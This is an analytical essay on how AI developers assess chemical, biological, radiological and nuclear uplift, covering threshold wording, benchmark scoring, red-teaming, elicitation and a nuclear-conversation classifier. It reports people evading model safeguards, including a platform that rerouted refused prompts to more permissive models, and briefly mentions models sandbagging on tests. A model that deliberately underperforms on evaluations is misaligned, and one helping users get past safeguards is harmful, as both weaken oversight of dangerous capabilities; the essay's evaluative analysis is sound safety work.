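Anthropic has changed its description of the more capable actor several times. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026). By early 2026 the wording referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026, introduced the present definition.

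Anthropic's update notes state that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", while the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which ConductAtlas quotes, calls the change "a clarification of the intent" of the earlier threshold. The card adds that Anthropic's past arguments that a model didn't cross the old threshold would also work for the new one. ConductAtlas points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that outside reviewers might disagree.

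The new wording makes the threshold easier to test, because it specifies that the model must replace a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. It probably also makes the threshold harder to reach. A model that made a team's existing experts much faster wouldn't meet it, because it wouldn't replace anyone. A model that replaced the specialist in designing a weapon wouldn't meet it either if the team still needed one to deploy the weapon, because the definition covers the whole project. However, the change from a moderately resourced team to a well-resourced one makes the threshold easier to reach, because a richer team can do more for itself and needs less from the model.

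If the new threshold is harder to cross overall, Anthropic's assurance about past verdicts is true but not very informative, because any model that fell short of the old threshold would also fall short of the new one. The assurance doesn't cover later models that would have crossed the old threshold but don't cross the new one. Mythos 5, which Anthropic assessed the month after the change, may be one of them. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2, even though it could help well-resourced actors without its safeguards. That judgment is easier to reconcile with a threshold about replacing a specialist than with one about assisting expert teams.

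### Why the same answer helps one person and not another

The same accurate answer can solve a problem for a trained biologist but not for a novice. Suppose both ask a chatbot why the cells they are growing keep dying, and it correctly lists six common causes. The biologist looks at the cells, rules out four of the causes and tests the other two that afternoon. The novice may be unable to tell the six apart, and the real cause may even be a clumsy movement that the novice didn't notice and never mentioned.

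A clear explanation of what a common instrument does might save a novice several days and add nothing to what a biologist knows. Basic explanations therefore tend to help novices most, although those novices may still be a long way from finishing. Specific advice about a failing experiment helps people who were able to get that far.

AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps by themselves, may weaken this pattern for computer work. Specialised biological AI tools usually need an expert operator. RAND tested seven leading models on choosing the right tool for a task, because agents might let people with limited training use such tools. If an agent can run the tool and interpret the result, the user no longer needs to understand every answer, but would still have to do the laboratory work.

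### Novices or experts

People worried about amateur attackers long before chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, published in 2014, discusses a 2003 article announcing that "the advent of the home molecular laboratory is not far off". It also quotes Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, who expected commercial kits to make the work easier for amateurs. The paper treats the idea that amateur biology would equip terrorists as one of the field's "myths".

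One reason to concentrate on novices is that there are so many of them. Millions of people have a science degree, and even a tiny improvement in each one's chances could matter if enough of them wanted to cause harm. Google also expects actors with low to medium resources to gain the most from a model. The argument for concentrating on experts is that they are already close to success, so a little help could be enough.

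Both arguments can be right about the facts, as an invented example shows. Suppose a weapon requires ten independent steps, 1,000 novices and 10 experts each try once, and a model raises everyone's chance of succeeding at each step by five percentage points.

| Group | Chance at each step | Chance of completing all ten | Expected successes in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices without the model | 30% | 0.0006% | 0.006 |
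| 1,000 novices with the model | 35% | 0.003% | 0.03 |
| 10 experts without the model | 75% | 5.6% | 0.6 |
| 10 experts with the model | 80% | 10.7% | 1.1 |

The model raises a novice's chance of success nearly fivefold and roughly doubles an expert's. But even with a hundred novices for every expert, it adds more than twenty times as many successes among experts as among novices. Anyone who measured uplift only as a ratio would therefore be wrong to worry more about the novices.

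If a later model raises the novices' chance at each step to 50%, each novice has about a one in a thousand chance of completing all ten. The group can then expect about one success, roughly as many as the experts. The novices are still much worse at every step, but there are enough of them to make up the difference. With fewer steps, they would match the experts at a lower chance per step. Someone who thinks novices are stuck at 30% will therefore want quite different tests from someone who expects them to reach 50% soon.

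The example leaves out most of what people argue about. Nobody knows how many members of either group would try. Experts have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice, but an inexperienced person may also attract attention by making mistakes or asking odd questions. The steps may not be independent, since someone who fails at one kind of laboratory work will probably fail at others. The table also counts every success equally, although an expert might do far more damage.

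If experts need the least help, a model could probably enable them to succeed before it could enable novices, so tests on novices would give a late warning. The frameworks appear to assume the reverse, since their lower levels concern novices and their higher levels concern experts. But the higher levels also involve a harder task, creating a novel weapon, and none of Anthropic's or OpenAI's levels directly measures how much a model helps an expert with a known weapon. Evidence about experts can still informally affect the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's thresholds, the company judged that Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed CB-1, and its evidence included information that "saves even experts substantial time".

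### Money and knowledge in two earlier attacks

Two cases from before chatbots help separate the effects of money from those of knowledge. The first is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement with thousands of followers, large assets and members with science degrees. It tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s but is not known to have killed anyone with them. Its chemical attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about 20 people and injured thousands.

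The biological programme failed even though it had enough money and a leader with graduate training in virology. The group probably lacked people with experience of this particular task, and it could hardly ask outsiders for advice without revealing what it was doing. A capable model might have provided that advice, which is much the same danger that CB-2 describes. But even with good advice, the group might still have failed at the laboratory work.

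The second case is the anthrax letters posted to American news organisations and two senators in 2001. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory had acted alone. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence could not by itself prove where the material had come from.

If the FBI was right, the attacker had no organisation behind him. He didn't need one because he had long experience and his employer provided the equipment and materials. He resembles the trained biologist whom Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions leave out, but differs greatly in that he already had a laboratory. In *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, Swiss life scientists described the letters as the only large-scale misuse of research so far. Most considered the risk very low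 compared with other criminal or terrorist threats, although they said so before chatbots could answer questions about biology.

In both cases experience seems to have mattered more than money, and access to a working laboratory also mattered in the second. This supports the worry about experts, but only moderately. Two cases are very few, and historical records rarely include people who gave up after a little reading, who are the people for whom a model might change the outcome.

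### What Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. All the people were working scientists, and several had links to state or military institutions. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries.

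| Case | Who used Claude | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator and users of a platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military links | Edited research documents and wrote much of the platform's code for rerouting prompts | Blocked the grant application that prompted the investigation |
| 2 | A researcher studying a virus with pandemic potential | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing over thousands of messages | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest class of models |
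| 3 | A customer of an account reseller, seeking funds for research at a state-associated laboratory | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| 4 | A state-supported researcher working on venoms | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and a system for optimising them | Left it largely unimpeded |
| 5 | A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme | Helped with the redesign and with progress reports | Left it largely unimpeded |

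Anthropic banned the accounts, but in three of the five cases Claude had already given substantial help, so the common description of these cases as blocked attempts is only partly right. In the first case, the platform's operator was back within days, and then changed the service so that prompts Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models.

The cases are good evidence that trained scientists with access to laboratories want to use these models and will evade restrictions to do so, but they show much less about what the scientists intended. Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm, and the same work could lead to vaccines or painkillers. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, says of the first case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised", in Dustin Volz's New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts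 to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, went further than Anthropic and told the newspaper that the cases were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI.

Even knowing what the users intended might not settle the matter, because a user can have an innocent purpose while their employer has a different one. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

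The cases also don't measure uplift, because nobody knows how far the same scientists would have got without Claude. Anthropic explicitly estimated the uplift only in the second case, and judged it limited and mostly clerical. In the third case, Claude saved a lot of time on a grant application, but this doesn't show that it helped with laboratory work.

The cases can't show whether experts are more dangerous than novices either. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and it banned the accounts in the fourth and fifth for using Claude from regions where the company doesn't offer it. A scientist doing similar work in a permitted country would not have broken that rule. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search found scientists because it covered institutions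 where they work, and it would have missed a novice acting alone.

Anthropic says so much of this work got through because it designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, not to block specialists working on new compounds. The company now argues that developers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have verified. Such checks would stop many customers of account resellers, but they would be less likely to stop an attacker employed by a legitimate laboratory, as the FBI believed the 2001 attacker was.

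## When an accurate answer is too incomplete to use

The scientists in Anthropic's cases probably knew enough to fill any gaps in what Claude told them. Someone else might not, and an answer can leave that person stuck even if everything in it is true. Google's reports describe answers by their accuracy, detail, completeness, novelty and actionability, and a harmless question shows how an answer can have some of these qualities without the others. Suppose several people ask a chatbot how to make croissants.

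| Quality | What it means | An answer that has it but lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What the answer states is true | "Fold butter into a yeast dough, shape it, let it rise and bake it" is accurate but gives almost no detail |
| Detail | The answer gives specifics, such as amounts and times | A recipe with exact amounts and the wrong oven temperature is detailed but inaccurate |
| Completeness | The answer includes everything the reader can't supply | A full recipe copied from a famous cookbook is complete but not novel |
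| Novelty | The answer adds something to what the reader could find with the baseline | An original idea for a filling, with no recipe, is novel but incomplete |
| Actionability | The answer is detailed and correct enough for the person in question to carry out | A professional baker could act on the one-sentence answer, although it gives almost no detail |

A missing step is usually a bigger problem than a missing detail because it is harder to notice. A beginner knows to ask for the oven temperature if a recipe doesn't give one, but won't suspect that the recipe left out chilling the dough until the butter melts.

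Experts can judge accuracy and detail from the text, and novelty by comparing the text with the web. Completeness and actionability are harder to judge because experts have to imagine a reader who knows far less than they do.

### What the multiple-choice tests measure

Google DeepMind first gave Gemini 3 Pro multiple-choice questions from outside benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The company shuffled the options and asked each question several times, because a model may favour an option because of its position or answer differently on different tries.

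One benchmark was LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse. It has more than 2,400 questions on practical biology, including finding information in papers, spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures and working with genetic sequences. Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on it, especially on the Cloning Scenarios subset, where it beat Google's previous best model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. That subset is hard but small. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that human experts score 60% on its 33 questions, so each question is worth about three percentage points.

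Choosing the right option is also easier than producing the answer. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes multiple choice as a concession that made the original benchmark easier to grade. In the new version, models often have to write their own answers and find the relevant paper or file themselves. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model and the type of task. The researchers also wrote new questions and chose longer, more complex procedures, so not all of the drop comes from removing the options.

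One group of tasks in LABBench2 resembles what a struggling experimenter would ask. Specialists put an error into a laboratory procedure and describe the bad result it would cause, and the model has to find the error. The researchers tell the model to name only one, because models otherwise tend to suggest several possible changes. A novice may be unable to choose among them, as with the dying cells in the previous section.

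Google's other main benchmark was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and why experiments with viruses go wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's score showed no statistically significant change. The test measures knowledge relevant to misuse but has no questions about misuse itself, because it leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

Later results on this test are less alarming than they look because of how it is scored. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer version, released in July 2026, in which each question lists between four and ten statements. The model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, with no partial credit. On the 107 questions that don't need an image, human experts scored 21.1%. Reflection AI's own open-weight model, Beam, scored 52%, and the best of the 13 models it compared scored 56.4%.

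Suppose every question had six statements and the judgements were independent. Someone who judged 77% of the statements correctly would get about 21% of the questions (0.77⁶) entirely right, while someone who judged 90% correctly would get about 53%. A model can therefore score more than twice as high as the experts by being moderately better at judging single statements. The model may still know more than the experts, but the gap in scores exaggerates the difference.

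Google considers the knowledge in these tests necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, so a low score is mildly reassuring, but a high score doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. This was a sensible way to use the tests when models did badly on them. By July 2025, however, all the models that Shanghai AI Lab examined, including a small open-weight one, had beaten the expert score on a widely used test of hazardous biological knowledge, although that score came from only two people.

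The same has happened on harder questions. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. All 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the expert reference score of 31%, with scores between 48.3% and 61%. Beam scored highest, yet Reflection AI rated its effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", partly because comparable open-weight models already existed. Once nearly every model passes a question set, it can no longer be used to rule out risk, and the risk rating depends on other tests.

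### Open-ended questions and red-teaming

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with open-ended questions, which require the model to write the answer itself. The questions covered imagined attackers with different resources, equipment and aims. In all four CBRN domains, the answers were generally accurate but contained little that wasn't already on the web, and they consistently lacked the detail that an actor with low to medium resources would need. They provided uplift mostly by saving time.

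Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes the equivalent test for the earlier model. The questions ranged from ones a non-expert might ask to ones that mostly require a doctorate and many years of experience. Specialists judged the answers on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and actionability. Some answers were precise and potentially actionable, but they didn't get the user past all the bottlenecks, the difficult steps on which an attack depends. Google's own questions left out chemical weapons, which only the outside testers covered.

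Open-ended questions have a weakness as a test of completeness, because testers may not follow up on a vague answer as a real user would. Google asked some of its questions in a series, but it calls these "static", which suggests that the testers fixed the later questions in advance.

Red-teamers can do that. As described in the first section, Google's experts worked through scenarios stage by stage and compared what they got with a short internet-only answer. The table shows their results for Gemini 3 Pro alongside those of the outside testers.

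| Domain | Google's red-teaming | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Benefits largely limited to time saved by combining public information; too little actionable detail and no correct route through several steps | Possible time savings for technically trained users; minimal and sometimes negative value for less trained ones |
| Radiological | The same as for biological and chemical | "Moderate" potential for misuse; answers not actionable or complete enough for significant uplift |
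| Nuclear | Answers generally accurate and actionable, but with little novelty compared with the web | The same as for radiological |

Google's single verdict on CBRN therefore rests on two different reasons. In the chemical, biological and radiological domains, the red-teamers found the answers too incomplete to use. In the nuclear domain, they found the answers usable but already public, so the verdict there depends on the argument about public information and shares its weaknesses. Someone who read only the summary sentence would probably assume that the nuclear answers were incomplete too.

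The outside testers did find the nuclear answers insufficiently actionable and complete. Google says their results were consistent with its own. The two sets of results agree on the overall level of uplift, but their descriptions differ on whether someone could act on the nuclear answers. The testers may have imagined a less capable actor or asked about different stages, but Google doesn't explain the difference. The testers' rating of "moderate" was the second lowest on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic.

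Three months earlier, red-teaming of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had produced a more worrying result. Eight experts inside Google and seven outside it estimated how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the chance of success without the model, but estimated that the model gave "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with web searches. It seems odd that a newer model with better LAB-Bench scores would offer only "minimal uplift".

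The exercises differed in ways that could explain this. Google chose the scenarios for Deep Think because earlier tests had raised early concerns, so the experts tested the areas where the model was most likely to help. Google also changed its definition of the threshold between the two exercises. And the two descriptions could both be fair, since a model can help a great deal with some parts of a plan while the remaining parts still stop the attacker. Google published neither set of scores in full, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the models and how much from the method.

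### The outside testers' finding on less trained users

The outside testers in Google DeepMind's report ran their own scenario-based red-teaming for biological and chemical weapons. Surprisingly, they found that the model was sometimes worse than no help to people with less technical training.

Google attributes the finding to answers that lacked detail and novelty compared with public sources. That would explain why the model didn't help people, but not why it left them worse off. An answer that adds nothing should make no difference, unless it also wastes their time or leads them away from a better source.

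Errors are a more plausible cause because a beginner may not notice them, as the MIT classroom exercise illustrated. Google DeepMind reported that outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think found that its answers varied and occasionally contained inaccuracies that "require expert knowledge to identify". Laboratory trials are a better test of whether wrong advice sets people back, because mistakes there affect the outcome.

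It is hard to say how much confidence the finding deserves. Google doesn't say how many testers there were or how they measured negative value. If specialists were guessing how a beginner would react, the result is an informed opinion about beginners. Google also doesn't name the organisations. The blogger Zvi couldn't understand why, since known testers could at least confirm the basic facts.

Google's later documents have not filled these gaps. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* introduced the next model in February 2026, but the blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* complains that the card gives only a quick summary of the safety framework tests.

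### Why a few gaps can ruin a long plan

Before Deep Think, Google's outside testers had generally concluded that its models couldn't turn their knowledge into "actionable, end-to-end, and error-free protocols". A model that makes only a few errors can still be inadequate, because those errors can make a long procedure fail.

Suppose a plan has 20 steps that must all go right, and the model's advice gives the user a 90% chance of getting each one right. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting them all right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A reviewer who checked the steps one at a time would find 18 good ones on average and might call the answer excellent, even though the user would fail about 88% of the time.

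As in the earlier ten-step examples, small improvements at each step add up. Someone who manages 90% per step has about a 12% chance of completing a twenty-step plan. If a model raises that to 95% per step, the chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The model could therefore triple the user's chance of success even though the plan would still fail almost two times out of three. Experts might truthfully call that model's answers incomplete because the user still has far to go, but that doesn't settle how much uplift the model gives, which depends on how far it has moved the user.

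The calculation also makes several assumptions that don't hold in real projects. The table shows what happens when one of them changes. All the figures are invented, and the advice for each step is right 90% of the time in every row except the second.

| Situation | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Every step must go right the first time | 12% |
| The same, but at 95% per step | 36% |
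| The user notices half of the errors and gets one more try at each | 32% |
| The user notices every error and gets one more try at each | 82% |
| Only eight of the steps can ruin the result | 43% |
| The user follows the majority of three models whose errors are independent | 57% |

Noticing errors makes the largest difference. If p is the chance of getting a step right and d is the chance of noticing an error, one retry raises the chance of passing the step to p + (1 − p) × d × p. With p at 90% and d at 50%, that is 94.5%. An expert who notices every error completes the plan 82% of the time, while a beginner who notices none stays at 12%, even though both received the same advice. This is probably the main reason the same model could save trained users time but do little for others.

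But trying again helps only if something changes. If the advice was wrong, following it more carefully will produce the same failure, and asking the same model again may produce the same mistake. The user also has to know which step failed. Someone who discovers only at the end that the result is useless has 20 steps to check and may have used up money or materials that are hard to replace.

Many steps tolerate some error, so an imperfect answer is more dangerous than a strict grader would think. BioLP-Bench, another test that Shanghai AI Lab used, accounts for this by asking a model to identify which errors in a laboratory procedure would make the work fail and which wouldn't matter. Human experts scored 38.4%, and the best model in July 2025 scored 45.1%. That model beat the experts at this task while missing more than half of the errors that would cause failure.

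A model's errors may instead fall on the steps that matter most. A model that was always right about 18 steps and always wrong about the other two would also average 90%, but its plan would never work. This is why Google asks about bottlenecks as well as average quality. Laurent and colleagues found similar unevenness in ordinary biology, where an overall score for working with genetic sequences did not show that every model did badly on particular skills.

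The steps may not be independent either. If a model tends to understand all of a procedure or none of it, its errors will cluster in the same attempts, and its chance of getting every step right could be far above 12%. If it always gets either every step right or every step wrong, that chance is 90%.

Follow-up questions can fill gaps the user notices. They help much less with a step that nobody mentioned, unless the user thinks to ask what might be missing. Even then, the model may fail to identify the step, or may list ten possibilities of which one is correct.

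Combining several models or checking them against published sources can catch a single model's errors. Reflection AI uses this idea in its own testing, where three models grade written biology answers and the majority decides. The 57% in the table is optimistic, though, because models learn from much of the same material and are likely to share some mistakes. A person relying on a majority vote would also need to recognise when two differently worded answers agree. Still, testing one model at a time can't show that a user with several models would face the same gaps.

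### Why the model left something out

A gap in an answer may reflect the limits of the model or the way someone tested it. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) includes "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques" in an example of a safety framework, to avoid underestimating models.

The simplest explanation for a poor answer is that the model was tested badly. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.2% on LAB-Bench's questions about faulty procedures when it could reason at length before answering and 63.0% when it couldn't. The lab also gave models no search tools on several sets of questions meant to be answered with them, and warned readers to interpret those scores with caution.

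Trivial faults can have the same effect. Reflection AI found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the marking software treat a clear choice as no answer. The team corrected this for every model. Testers look for such problems by reading transcripts, giving the model more time and tools, and wording the questions in several ways. If the answers improve, the earlier result reflected the limits of the test, and a patient attacker could do better than it implied.

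A model may also be able to answer but refuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes altered models that refused almost every request involving harmful content, even requests only to recognise or explain it. Until the researchers bypassed the refusals, they couldn't tell whether the abilities were intact behind a "refusal gate". An assessment that depends on refusals holds only as long as the model keeps refusing, which is why OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses.

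Partial refusals are harder to count than outright ones because they can look like ignorance. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) sorts answers to harmless requests into four groups: helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partly refusing and fully refusing. The same groups would be useful for dangerous requests, because a vague reply about a weapon might be either a failed attempt to help or a partial refusal.

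Published scores don't always separate refusals from wrong answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Reflection AI counted every response that didn't match the correct answer as wrong, including any refusals. It did separate them on a test of advanced biology, where Beam answered 37.9% of questions correctly and refused 4.9%. Leaving out the refusals raised its score to 39.8%. That difference is small, but it could be large for a model with stricter safeguards. Reflection AI also counted only explicit refusals, so a deliberately vague reply would still have looked like a mistake.

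The developer may also have removed the relevant material from the training data, in which case a user who gets past the refusals gains little. But the user might supply the missing material by giving the model documents or letting it search the web. With open weights, someone could also train the model further. Laurent and colleagues found that search and other tools substantially improved models' scores on questions about papers, patents and clinical trials, though specialised databases remained difficult. Testers can check for this by giving the model the sources and seeing whether it can then complete the answer. If it can, the verdict should cover the model together with whatever an attacker could give it.

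It is reasonable to conclude that the model lacks the ability only when these explanations fail. Even then the conclusion is provisional, because an untried prompt might work better. The model might also be underperforming on purpose, a behaviour called sandbagging, which Shanghai AI Lab tests for separately. A true lack of ability is the best support for a verdict of "too incomplete", because rewording the prompt won't overcome it, though the verdict may not hold for the next model.

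Google DeepMind doesn't say which of these causes explains the missing detail in Gemini 3 Pro's answers. For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, it stated that the capability tests ran without the mitigations it later added. For Gemini 3 Pro, it calls the outside testers' results a baseline for anticipating the effect of further mitigations, which suggests that some safeguards were not yet in place. But if the model's own refusals or evasions caused some of the gaps, a user who bypassed them would get more complete answers than those Google's experts judged.

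## How the four kinds of weapon differ

An attacker with a complete and correct answer still needs materials, equipment and practice. The importance of each varies by weapon, so answers of the same quality can give very different uplift in the four CBRN domains.

### What limits an attacker besides information

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which almost every country has joined, restricts the most dangerous chemicals and many of their precursors, the substances used to make them. Some precursors have ordinary industrial uses, so governments can't simply ban them, but an unusual order may attract attention. Someone who obtains the ingredients must then work with them without poisoning themselves. Chemicals don't reproduce, so more casualties generally require more material, and a larger operation is harder to hide.

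Biological weapons are made from living organisms or from viruses, which need living cells to multiply. A small amount can multiply, and a contagious disease can spread far beyond the place of release. Quantity therefore matters less than getting the right organism and keeping it alive, which takes practical skill. Culture collections restrict who may order dangerous organisms, and many DNA synthesis companies screen their orders.

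A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The idea is simple, so the main obstacle is getting a strong enough source. Hospitals and factories use such sources under licence. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took one from an abandoned clinic without knowing what it was. Four people died, and the material contaminated about 250. The accident shows that a stolen source can do harm without any expertise. It also suggests that a radiological attack might kill relatively few people and do most of its damage through disruption and cleanup costs.

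A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes a large industry to produce. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent more than 80% of its budget on the plants that produced the material. Governments guard existing stocks, and international inspectors monitor civilian ones in most countries.

"Accurate but incomplete" therefore describes a different gap in each domain.

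| Domain | Main limits besides information | What an accurate answer may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Controlled precursors, safe handling, quantity | Advice on working safely or on a larger scale |
| Biological | Access to the organism, practical skill | The judgement to see what has gone wrong and correct it |
| Radiological | A strong source, protection while handling it | Possibly nothing in the text, since the missing item is the source |
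| Nuclear | Fissile material, industrial capacity | Engineering details that governments keep secret |

If k is an actor's chance of getting the knowledge right, and m is the chance that everything else then works out, the chance of success is k × m. A model that improves only the knowledge, from k₀ to k₁, adds m × (k₁ − k₀) to that chance, and even a flawless model can't raise it above m.

As a made-up example, suppose a model raises k from 50% to 100%. If m is one in ten, the chance of success rises by five percentage points. If m is one in a million, equally good answers raise the chance by only one in two million.

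### Why usable nuclear answers did not count as severe uplift

This helps explain why Google DeepMind found minimal uplift in the nuclear domain even though Gemini 3 Pro's answers there were usable. It gives the answers' lack of novelty as the reason.

The difficulty of getting fissile material is a stronger reason, although Google doesn't mention it when reporting the nuclear result. An answer could be actionable at one stage of a scenario, such as a calculation, but add very little expected harm because the person has no material to build with and can't complete another stage.

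History supports this. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and judged their design credible. For people like them k was already fairly high, though the experiment doesn't show what a novice could do. Digi24's *Guvernul SUA se teme că AI-ul ar putea crea o armă nucleară*, a Romanian news article, points out that the science behind the first bombs is 80 years old and that North Korea obtained nuclear weapons without a chatbot.

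Severity has the opposite effect. Suppose a successful nuclear attack would kill 100,000 people. If m is one in a million, the model in the example adds 0.05 expected deaths per attempt. If a different weapon would kill 1,000 people and m is one in ten, the same model adds 50. The two figures would be equal if m for the nuclear weapon were one in a thousand. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how well governments guard their fissile material, which nobody can learn by questioning a model.

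The argument also applies only to actors who lack the material. A government that already had some, or could make it, might save years through better engineering advice. Google's threshold excludes such governments, so the company's verdict doesn't show that the model would be useless to them.

Radiological weapons require different reasoning because strong radioactive sources are far more common than fissile material. The low expected death toll may keep a radiological scenario below the "severe scale" in Google's threshold. But Google's outside testers gave radiological and nuclear risks a single rating, "moderate", so readers can't tell whether they rated one higher than the other.

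### When the reference answers are secret

Testers can grade a model's answer only if they know the correct one. Biologists can usually look it up in published papers, but governments classify many of the correct answers about nuclear weapons.

A tester without a security clearance can check a nuclear answer only against public sources. If the model adds a detail missing from those sources, the tester may be unable to tell whether it is a correct inference or made up. A tester with clearance might recognise the detail, but confirming it to the developer could disclose a secret. Even a published score could disclose one if readers knew the questions and the model's answers.

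Google's comparison with the web has the same limitation. It can show that most of an answer was public, but not whether the rest was correct. Google doesn't say in its report whether its nuclear experts could consult classified information.

Anthropic has dealt with this by letting the government test its models. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The pilot programme also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

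This arrangement lets the right experts examine the model, but the public learns little about what they found. Digi24, which recounts interviews from the magazine Wired, describes both organisations' answers about the possible risks as rather vague and concludes that outsiders cannot tell how much Claude or another chatbot might help someone build a nuclear weapon.

### The nuclear classifier

The published work by the NNSA and Anthropic is about a safeguard. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development instead of energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the contents. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier.

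Anthropic couldn't show the NNSA its customers' conversations, and the agency couldn't share everything it knew. They therefore tested the classifier on artificial prompts that Anthropic generated from the NNSA's examples. The agency checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic made changes in response. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

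The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, the figure that Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported when Anthropic announced the tool on 21 August 2025.

These percentages show that the test set was unlike real traffic. The classifier missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts and made no other errors, so an overall error rate of 3.8% means that about 73% of the prompts were concerning (3.8 / 5.2). With 300 prompts, that would be roughly 220 concerning ones, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and about 80 harmless ones.

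Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of getting all 80 right (0.99⁸⁰). Suppose that, in real use, one in a thousand conversations about nuclear subjects is concerning. Out of 100,000 such conversations, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

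The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic then had another system summarise groups of flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that these were harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performs well in real use but gives no error rates for that use.

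These figures show how well a filter recognises a type of conversation. They don't measure uplift, because a filter can work well on a model that has no dangerous knowledge. Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, told Wired that he didn't find current models very worrying in most cases but thought caution sensible because nobody knows what they will be able to do in five years. He supported the cooperation, though he said its secrecy requires a lot of trust in the people who decide what the classifier should catch. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to giving largely unregulated companies access to such sensitive information at all.

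The partnership also depends on politics. In 2026, after an order from President Trump, an NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. The order came during a dispute over military use of Claude and was unrelated to how well the testing worked.

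### Why most public evidence is biological

Secrecy explains why there is little nuclear evidence, but not why there is little chemical evidence. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, shows that testing was uneven in late 2025. Anthropic did not run chemical tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or have outsiders run them. The tests listed for OpenAI's GPT-5 were almost entirely biological, even though OpenAI treated the model as High capability in both biology and chemistry.

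Google and xAI tested chemistry separately, using the chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice benchmark with a separate set for biology. Google was the only developer in the comparison with tests in all four domains. Meta said it had run tests on such weapons but gave no details, and the comparison found no mention of such tests by the three Chinese developers.

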